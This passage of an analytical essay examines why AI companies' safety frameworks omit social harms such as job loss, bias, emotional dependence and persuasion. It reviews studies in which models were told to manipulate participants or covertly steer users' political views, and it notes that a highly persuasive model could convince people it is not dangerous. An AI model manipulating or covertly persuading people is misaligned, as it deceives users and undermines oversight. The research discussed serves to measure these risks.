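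The results from Hoes and Gilardi also offer the companies limited support. The attention argument depends on the opposite effect, in which work on ordinary harms draws effort away from catastrophes. That is plausible inside a company, since staff hours are limited in a way that a survey respondent's capacity for worry is not. But a company could avoid it by giving a different team responsibility for social harms, with its own thresholds and budget. The need to protect attention is therefore a good reason for separate teams, but a weaker one for having no thresholds on social harms.

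### Capability thresholds and harms that depend on use

A capability threshold works best when a model becomes dangerous by gaining an ability. A model that can't help design a pathogen poses no risk of that kind, but once a model can, the company needs safeguards wherever people use it. The Frontier Model Forum values this "if-then" structure because it lets companies wait until a safeguard is necessary without adding it too late.

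Social harms depend more on how people use a model than on the most it can do. The same model might rank job applicants fairly under one employer's instructions and unfairly under another's. A chatbot's personality and its memory of past conversations may affect a lonely user more than its skill at mathematics. Emissions from a data centre depend on how many people use the model and how the local grid generates electricity. A test of a model's maximum capability would miss these causes.

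However, frameworks already address more than ability. OpenAI's retesting rule, for example, covers changes in how it offers a model. One of OpenAI's research categories covers a model's "ability and propensity" to undermine safeguards, where propensity means what the model tends to do. Meta's threat scenarios also include propensities, and its risk ratings account for how it plans to release the model.

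Bias is a propensity that developers know how to test. They can have a model score two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the scores. A framework could set a maximum gap between those scores for a model that the company markets for recruitment. The test wouldn't cover every employer's instructions, just as tests of biological knowledge don't cover every attacker's plan.

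Job loss fits a capability threshold more easily. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable, mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The company could write a similar threshold for the work of claims handlers or accountants. It would be harder to decide what to do when a model reached that threshold, because customers are paying for a model that can do the job.

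Of the omitted harms, environmental damage fits the frameworks worst, because electricity use is neither a capability nor a tendency of a model. A company could limit energy per query or emissions from training, but these would be limits on its own operations, and testing the model's behaviour wouldn't help to enforce them. The argument for leaving out harms that don't fit the frameworks is therefore convincing in this case. Emotional dependence is an intermediate case, since a developer can test whether a chatbot encourages attachment but can't easily predict how months of use will affect someone.

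### The meaning of "safety"

Some critics of a wider scope worry that "safety" will lose its meaning. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the word has broadened. The idea of concept creep comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts of harm tend to expand over time. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, but now also covers excluding an adult colleague.

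Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, an engineering discipline concerned with systems such as power plants and aircraft. It usually defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has since expanded to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustices such as biased hiring, and milder harms, such as effects on mood and wellbeing that fall short of severe psychological injury.

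Broadening the meaning of "safety" causes problems. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after an international AI summit in 2023 that safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". If the word covers everything desirable, it is harder to decide what to test and to recognise when goals conflict. Companies may present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing". Researchers have also split into factions over which problems belong to the field.

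Fearnley and Habli also describe benefits of the expansion, though they don't judge whether it is good or bad overall. A wider view can show how different risks combine, and it pushes developers to state exactly which harms they have dealt with and for whom.

The paper's history of the word "safety" supports the companies less than they might expect. The traditional definition includes environmental damage, which their frameworks omit. The paper also counts existential risk as part of the word's expansion, yet loss of human control over AI is one of the dangers that frameworks most commonly address. A company that returned to the older meaning would therefore have to consider pollution and might have to drop loss of control. Companies can still defend a narrow scope as a way to stay focused, but they can't claim that it matches the traditional meaning of safety.

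### Division of labour

One argument for a narrow scope is that society gives different problems to different institutions. Fearnley and Habli quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. By the same reasoning, a safety framework can leave biased hiring to regulators, courts and a company's other policies. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes frameworks as an additional layer on top of broader risk management.

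This argument assumes that the other policies work, which is a separate question. If existing law justified leaving out discrimination, it would also justify leaving out biological weapons. Terrorism and hacking are already crimes, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that international laws and norms may apply to the risks that frameworks cover.

Defenders can reply that a court can compensate a rejected job applicant but can't undo a pandemic. This is true and a good reason to put more effort into preventing pandemics. But the argument then depends on whether people can repair the harm afterwards, so it has the same problems as OpenAI's fifth criterion.

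The argument from division of labour also depends on someone else dealing with the excluded harms. The US safety agency can leave discrimination alone because another agency enforces the law against it. An applicant who suspects bias can bring a claim, though proving it may be hard without access to the model. A worker whose employer replaces them with software often has no comparable claim, since employers are usually free to change how they get work done. The argument is therefore much stronger for leaving out discrimination than for leaving out job loss.

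### Competence and authority

Even if a developer could measure job loss accurately, it would still have to decide how much was too much. Suppose a model would make insurance cheaper for millions of customers but eliminate 50,000 jobs. Biologists and engineers at an AI company have no special expertise in judging that trade-off and, more importantly, nobody elected them to do it. A company that held back a useful product to protect certain jobs would be making labour policy for people who had no say in it. A company that set its own carbon limits for the industry would likewise be making climate policy.

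The Frontier Model Forum offers some support for this view, arguing that countries generally agree about the dangers that frameworks cover, whereas cultural factors may shape how people see other AI risks. Almost every government wants to prevent a biological attack, but they disagree widely about how far to protect workers from new technology.

But the authority problem also applies to catastrophic risks. The same report accepts that decisions about acceptable risk require public discussion and democratic governance. When OpenAI releases a model with safeguards, it judges what chance of a pandemic to accept in return for better medical research, though no electorate has voted on that. Companies have already solved the competence problem in other fields by hiring experts, as they did for biosecurity, and they could hire labour economists too.

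A framework can also require a company to act on a danger without putting it in charge of public policy. OpenAI commits to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness at the Critical biological threshold, and makes a similar commitment on cyberdefence at the High cybersecurity threshold. For employment, a company could test which jobs its models can do, publish the results before release and give governments time to prepare. Elected officials would still decide whether to slow adoption, retrain workers or do nothing. The authority argument is a strong objection to letting a company block a model to save jobs, but it doesn't apply to testing and disclosure.

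## Arguments that the exclusions are convenient

Critics of the narrow scope argue that widening it would cost developers money. A company gives up very little revenue when it refuses to help a terrorist or stops a model from escaping control, but most excluded harms come from ordinary, profitable use. For example, a developer earns money from an insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI agents, and from a lonely subscriber who is too attached to a chatbot to cancel. A threshold for job loss or emotional dependence could force the company to turn away this business, and critics suspect that this is why no such threshold exists.

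The pattern is real, but it has exceptions. Companies track automated AI research even though they want to use it themselves, and those that track cyberattacks have to restrict a skill that security firms pay for. Conversely, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate imagery. That harm comes from abusive users, so fear of losing sales is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

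### Three versions of the charge

The charge of convenience can mean at least three things, which predict different behaviour.

| Version | What happened inside the company | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate avoidance | Leaders considered tracking a harm and left it out because it would hurt sales | Companies track only dangers that cost them little, and keep quiet about the rest |
| Unexamined bias | The people who wrote the framework came from a field that equated safety with preventing catastrophe, and nobody asked about other harms | Researchers with nothing to sell have the same blind spots, and leaders seem unaware of the missing harms |
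| Convenient method | The company chose a defensible method that happens to miss harms from ordinary use, and had little reason to look for a better one | Companies accept some costs for dangers that fit the method, and leave out harms that don't fit even when they know about them |

Only deliberate avoidance involves bad faith. People who sincerely want to keep attention on the gravest risks could still settle on a convenient method. Even then, incentives would matter, because a company has more reason to fix a method that misses terrorists than one that misses the effects of its best-selling product.

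### Similar gaps in academic research

Academic research on AI safety is also narrow, which is some evidence of unexamined bias. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers, meaning work on risks such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Only 11% of them mentioned harm to people or social groups in the title or abstract, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

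Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a paper mainly about bias in a language model usually counted as ethics. Silva therefore also looked at the papers' wording, whatever their label. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

Silva concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The counts show that the two fields are separate, but not why. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or methods of controlling AI systems. That number should be much higher if researchers were simply putting catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. Most of the safety papers (94%) relied on automated measurements, and hardly any studied people or systems in actual use. Researchers seem to prefer problems they can measure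 on a model alone, which fits an explanation based on convenient methods at least as well as one based on bias about whose harm matters.

Companies' own documents show that they neglect some social harms more than others. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical reports and model cards of seven American and Chinese developers from 2022 to 2025. They found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start, while addiction to chatbots and deskilling (losing abilities by leaving the work to AI) received little attention.

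Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the difference. Discrimination is often illegal, it shows up in a model's text, and it makes users uncomfortable. Addiction builds up over many conversations, and a company has no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use its product less. They acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception, so it is a hypothesis. It fits the two frameworks that cover discrimination, NVIDIA's and Cohere's, because both companies sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to fear lawsuits over biased software. According to Silva, NVIDIA's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review cases of unlawful discrimination at scale.

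A company's convenient exclusions can also end up in law if lawmakers copy its framework. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests, and notes that technology companies often promote legal standards modelled on their internal practices.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine AI companies. Its list of risks largely matches company policies and recent laws. The list isn't designed to cover structural risks, which arise when AI changes the systems and incentives around it, as it might in the labour market. But it does cover addiction to AI systems and emotional dependence on them, so these harms are not obviously impossible to audit.

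### The philosophical case for a wider scope

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from AI systems. They compare this definition with a narrower one that covers only catastrophes from future systems, asking which better explains what safety research has in common and which would do more to reduce harm.

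They argue that ordinary and catastrophic harms share causes and remedies. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Techniques for tracing how a model reaches an answer, or for making it harder to trick, help with both problems.

They argue that, to reduce harm, a field should rank projects by how much harm each would prevent. A narrow definition of safety instead puts catastrophes first automatically and keeps experts on other harms out of policy discussions. It may also let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

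Some people worry that work on catastrophes would lose its priority under the wider definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would keep its priority if it prevented the most harm, and should lose it otherwise. Their reply is right in principle, but it requires people to compare a bias they can measure with a pandemic whose probability they can only guess. If people tend to favor measurable problems in such comparisons, a fixed priority for catastrophes could be a sensible precaution.

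Their argument is also about a field of research, which can support thousands of projects at once. A company uses a framework to decide when to hold back a model, so a harm can deserve research without needing a threshold. But the argument does put the burden of proof on companies. If a harm from AI is a safety problem by default, a company needs a reason to leave it out and has to show, case by case, that the harm is small or slow.

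*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes a smaller expansion of scope. It would add psychological harm, defined broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress, to the traditional engineering definition of safety. Even passing frustration would count as harm, but a system would be unsafe only if the risk of harm was unacceptable.

Fearnley and colleagues argue that engineers could include psychological harm in methods they already use, such as the bow-tie diagram. The diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the controls that might prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the controls that might limit them on the right. If the event is abusive output from a chatbot, extra testing would go on the left, and a limit on how much each person can use the chatbot would go on the right.

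They would not add systemic harms, such as society-wide discrimination. These harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so engineers often can't identify them from a model's outputs. Trying to prevent them all would also overload the discipline. By this standard, a safety assessment should cover severe emotional dependence and environmental damage, but not job loss or discrimination as such.

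The boundary is less firm than it looks, because some excluded harms could qualify through their effects on mental health. Fearnley and colleagues suppose that people whom AI systems falsely accused of being in debt suffered psychological harm. Losing a job or being turned down for one because of a biased model can be just as distressing.

Even so, university researchers who don't sell chatbots would leave out systemic harms for practical reasons, so there is less need to assume that companies left job loss out of their frameworks to avoid the issue. The researchers' reasoning also weakens any claim that emotional dependence is too vague for a safety assessment.

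### Harms that accumulate

Frameworks focus on single disasters. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this is a mistake even for someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation. The paper distinguishes a "decisive" existential catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI system causes a sudden disaster, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse.

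Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and countries that no longer trust one another fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

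The harms in this story make each other worse. Unemployment makes people angrier, distrust makes the anger harder to calm, and both leave governments less able to deal with the blackout. Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to argue that such feedback can push a society past a point of no return.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. COVID-19, for example, quickly disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. She answers that a simpler model would be less realistic, and that the difficulty is a reason to monitor how harms interact.

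The scenario shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but doesn't estimate its likelihood. Its final shock is a cyberattack, a risk OpenAI and Google already track. Someone who accepts the whole scenario might conclude that preventing the attack is more practical than repairing everything that made society fragile.

Kasirzadeh proposes addressing accumulating harms through a network of public bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, alongside central oversight of advanced AI. Developers could supply those bodies with data. Her argument therefore supports having companies measure and report social harms more strongly than it supports having each company decide alone when society has become too fragile for another release.

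### A worked example

Small harms might also matter without any collapse, because there are so many of them. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, which can reasonably be read as at least $200 billion. Suppose AI caused the following hypothetical losses in one country in one year.

| Loss | People affected | Average loss per person | Total |
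|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost after AI replaces workers | 4 million | $40,000 | $160 billion |
| Pay lost because of biased hiring software | 10 million | $3,000 | $30 billion |
| Higher electricity bills because of data centres | 100 million | $200 | $20 billion |
| Treatment and missed work because of emotional dependence | 2 million | $5,000 | $10 billion |
| **All losses** | | | **$220 billion** |

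The total is above the threshold, but no single event comes close to it. If one employer dismissed 20,000 people, for example, their lost pay would be $800 million, or 0.4% of $200 billion.

OpenAI can't reasonably object to adding up small losses. A cyberattack might cause $200 billion of damage through small losses to millions of households and firms, and a sensible assessment would count them together. But those losses would have a common cause, so one safeguard could prevent them all, whereas biased hiring software and high electricity bills would need separate remedies. OpenAI judges severity within one area of capability at a time, so it makes more sense to add up losses of the same kind. In the example, only job loss then comes near the threshold, because the other three harms together cost $60 billion.

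Whether a harm reaches $200 billion also depends on the period over which it is counted. Job losses of $160 billion a year would pass that figure after 15 months, and any continuing harm will pass it eventually. OpenAI's definition sets no time limit, which matters much more for a gradual harm than for a sudden attack. A company would have to choose a period, such as a year, before it looked at the results.

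When biased software denies one applicant a job, another applicant gets it, and when workers are dismissed, their employer saves their wages. These losses are partly someone else's gain, but so are losses from theft. A company that counts stolen money as damage but ignores lost wages needs a reason other than the size of the loss. It could answer that theft is a crime and dismissal usually isn't, but it would then be excluding job loss because it is lawful.

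Responsibility is also hard to divide. If four developers each caused a quarter of the losses, each could truthfully say that its share was only $55 billion. Judging each company by its own share would let the industry as a whole cause severe harm without any company crossing the threshold. A better rule would use the total to decide whether the harm needs tracking, and each company's share to decide how much that company should do about it.

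A dollar total can also hide differences in how much people suffer. Most households could absorb an extra $200 on their electricity bills, but someone who loses $40,000 could also lose their home. And if Kasirzadeh is right that harms make one another worse, adding them up could understate the damage.

A company can legitimately add up small losses if they have a similar cause and fall within a fixed period, and if it treats transfers of money consistently. Job loss could then meet OpenAI's severity criterion, which would leave speed and reversibility as the main grounds for excluding it.

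### Company leaders' warnings about jobs

In a May 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to 10–20%. That July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of work, such as customer support, could disappear entirely. Neither company's framework has a threshold for job loss.

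Even a milder version of Amodei's forecast would exceed OpenAI's threshold for economic damage, if lost pay counts. The US labour force has about 170 million people. If unemployment rose by five percentage points, which is less than Amodei warned of, about 8.5 million more people would be out of work. If each lost $40,000 a year in pay, the total would be about $340 billion a year.

The warnings show that people at the top of both companies have thought about job loss, so unexamined bias is a poor explanation for why the frameworks leave it out. The warnings are also evidence against the idea that the companies want to hide the problem. But a warning restricts a company much less than a threshold would, and it can even work as advertising, since software that can do the work of junior staff is worth a lot to employers.

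An elected government can't learn from a forecast in an interview which jobs a particular model can do or when it will go on sale. This weakens the possible defense that a public warning is enough because it gives governments time to act.

### The cost of tracked dangers

A cyber threshold that OpenAI had written itself helped cause the company's slowdown over Astra in August 2026. This is evidence against the claim that companies' frameworks cover only dangers that don't interfere with their business.

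But the framework wasn't the only reason. Altman had already said in July that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems has strong reasons to stop and check its security, whatever its framework requires. The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits instead of ad hoc decisions.

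On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

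Anthropic's shares jumped on the news that it was delaying its next AI model, only 11 days after the company joined the stock market, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Investors may therefore not have seen the delay as costly. The jump doesn't prove that the delay did no commercial harm, since share prices move for many reasons and a rival could still gain ground, but it makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so it serves both safety and the company's commercial interest.

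The delay's connection to Anthropic's framework is also loose. Amodei presented it as a decision to hold the company to a higher standard, not as something a capability threshold required. In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It did not slow development broadly at that point, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

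The two delays show that companies will give up time and computing power to deal with catastrophic risks, but not that they would accept a lasting loss of sales. Once OpenAI had added safeguards, it could sell Astra to nearly everyone who wanted it. But a safeguard that stopped insurers from replacing their claims staff would remove much of what the insurers were paying for. The delays therefore refute the claim that companies track only categories that are harmless to their business, but companies may still avoid the categories that would cost them most.

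### The version that fits the evidence

The weakest version of the argument is that companies left these harms out deliberately. None of these critics cites a document in which a company rejects a category to protect its sales, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some costs for safety. Unexamined bias may explain why the first frameworks were narrow, but it can't explain why job loss is still missing. Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times since Amodei warned about job loss, and the policy still has no threshold for it.

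The criticism that the companies' method is convenient for them still holds, and it is strongest for job loss. There are honest reasons to build frameworks around sudden disasters and dangerous abilities, but this method leaves out a harm that the companies themselves expect to be very large, and they have little financial reason to change it. Leaving out emotional dependence is also hard to excuse, because *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it and Fearnley and colleagues explain how engineers could assess psychological harm.

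The evidence that convenience explains the exclusion is weaker for discrimination, because companies have tested for it since the early days of chatbots and many business customers want them to prevent it. It is hard to tell whether companies exclude environmental damage for convenience or on principle, because capability tests are poorly suited to electricity use and limiting it would also be expensive.

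Companies could settle much of the argument by publishing which harms they considered for their frameworks and which criterion each excluded harm failed. If OpenAI's records showed that staff had assessed job loss and rejected it because governments would have time to respond, the case that the exclusion was principled would look much stronger. Critics would have a better case for unexamined bias if the records showed that nobody had ever proposed including it.

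## Persuasion, a category removed by one developer and added by another

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for a closely related danger, harmful manipulation. The two companies build similar products and can read the same published research, so their disagreement is the closest thing to a test of whether frameworks follow stated principles.

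### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but that a model could produce anything within its ability at almost no cost. It set the category's risk levels by comparing models with human persuaders.

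| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Negligible effects, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Cheap help for scams, biased journalism and political campaigns |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
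| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets |

A High rating after safeguards would have blocked a release. But the framework doesn't define a country-wide change agent, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would compare a chatbot with one.

### The removal in April 2025

When OpenAI dropped the category, it wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion).

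For the societal part, OpenAI pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops a standard for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records can help expose a faked photograph, but they do little about a chatbot that argues well, because its users already know they are talking to an AI.

OpenAI didn't specify which of its five criteria persuasion failed. It also left persuasion off its list of research categories. The only technical reason thezvi could find for removing it was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The severity criterion is at least as likely to be the reason, since OpenAI refers to its "specific definition of severe harms" in the same sentence. thezvi also doubts that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, since such a model could presumably convince people that it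 wasn't dangerous.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them.

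An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, defended the removal. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, and added that the risk is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. His argument has some merit, because the skill that makes a model persuasive also makes it good at explaining things, and few people would want a safeguard that removed that skill.

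### Google DeepMind's threshold

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's new threshold on 22 September. It applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. They wrote that the threshold built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that a Google DeepMind representative also mentioned new tests with human participants.

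Google's category is narrower than OpenAI's old one. Google's researchers define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. Persuading someone with sound evidence doesn't count. The threshold also covers only misuse by threat actors, so it doesn't clearly apply to a company that quietly steers its own users.

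Google still calls the threshold exploratory and sets no figure for how many people must change their minds or by how much. The lower thresholds it added in April 2026 don't cover manipulation.

In its reasoning about security, Google acknowledges the "lower velocity of harm" from manipulation and believes that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI probably dropped persuasion for very similar reasons. But Google concludes only that it shouldn't adopt security measures that would greatly hinder innovation. It treats slow and partly preventable harm as a reason for moderate precautions, whereas OpenAI's criteria make such harm a reason to exclude the category.

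### The return of manipulation in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on compliance with Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other risks (cyber offence, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation.

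OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and at an early stage. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. The document acknowledges the risk but sets no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards or delay a release.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Google DeepMind published its evidence in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the method's three phases.

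1. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group read cards with arguments slanted towards one side. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal of winning them over but instructions not to deceive them. The last group talked to a model with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
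3. Participants rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers then told them what the study was really about.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured.

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
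|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model had the largest effect on investment decisions, where 62% of the people who talked to the manipulative model staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On public policy, 40% were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34%, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. On health, the model that wasn't told to manipulate did no better than the cards. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two countries, so a company that tests only Americans could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

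In the policy conversations, the researchers also found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other model, yet the two changed about the same number of people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less persuasion. A developer therefore can't judge the danger just by counting manipulative phrases with software. It has to test the model on people, which takes longer and costs more.

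The effects measured in these studies are far from severe harm. The stakes were a few dollars, because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm. The researchers measured views straight after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the effects lasted. The comparison group read cards, so some of the effect may come from having a conversation rather than from manipulation.

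### Trials of political persuasion

Larger trials show how persuasive AI can be when people agree to talk to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by an average of 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

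Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added more, as did a technique that predicted which of several replies would be most persuasive. That technique made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This somewhat supports OpenAI's argument for societal solutions, because a safeguard at one leading company can't stop people from using a small model elsewhere. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

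*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in listeners' views | Extra change when AI did the persuading |
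|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Debaters coached by the AI that had beaten them didn't do significantly better. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut the checkable claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners could rarely tell the difference. This makes Google's distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion hard to apply, because a long list of facts can overwhelm someone's judgement without any appeal to fear or guilt.

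AI also affected what people did. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour in experiments that included signing real petitions.

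When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

These trials paid people to discuss a chosen subject, which users of ordinary chatbots may never raise. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's existing views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had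 one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, these effects amount to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

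This is partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also brief, and people who saw more of them were no more persuaded.

Participants who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that deployed one might lose customers.

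The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But the researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

### Measurability and severity

Researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness before release by recruiting thousands of people, comparing the model with a human or a control group, and estimating the effect with a margin of error. The anonymous researcher was right that such tests don't predict what happens after release, since the effect in ordinary use can be a tenth as large. But OpenAI's criterion doesn't require such predictions, and a company could combine a persuasion test with data on how often users discuss politics.

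There is a good case that persuasion is also net new, because no tool from 2021 could out-argue champion debaters in thousands of conversations at once. It is much less clear that the harm is severe. Suppose 30% of voters used a chatbot that secretly favoured a ballot measure, and support among them rose by one percentage point. Overall support would rise by 0.3 points, enough to change the result only if the measure would otherwise have got between 49.7% and 50% of the vote. If all of those voters had an openly persuasive conversation and moved by 21 points, overall support would rise by 6.3 points, but a company can't make its users have that conversation.

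OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of deaths, injuries or economic damage, so even a changed election result doesn't easily qualify. A rigged vote could lead to a war or a ruinous policy, but it could also lead to neither. A changed result would qualify if the definition also counted damage to democracy itself.

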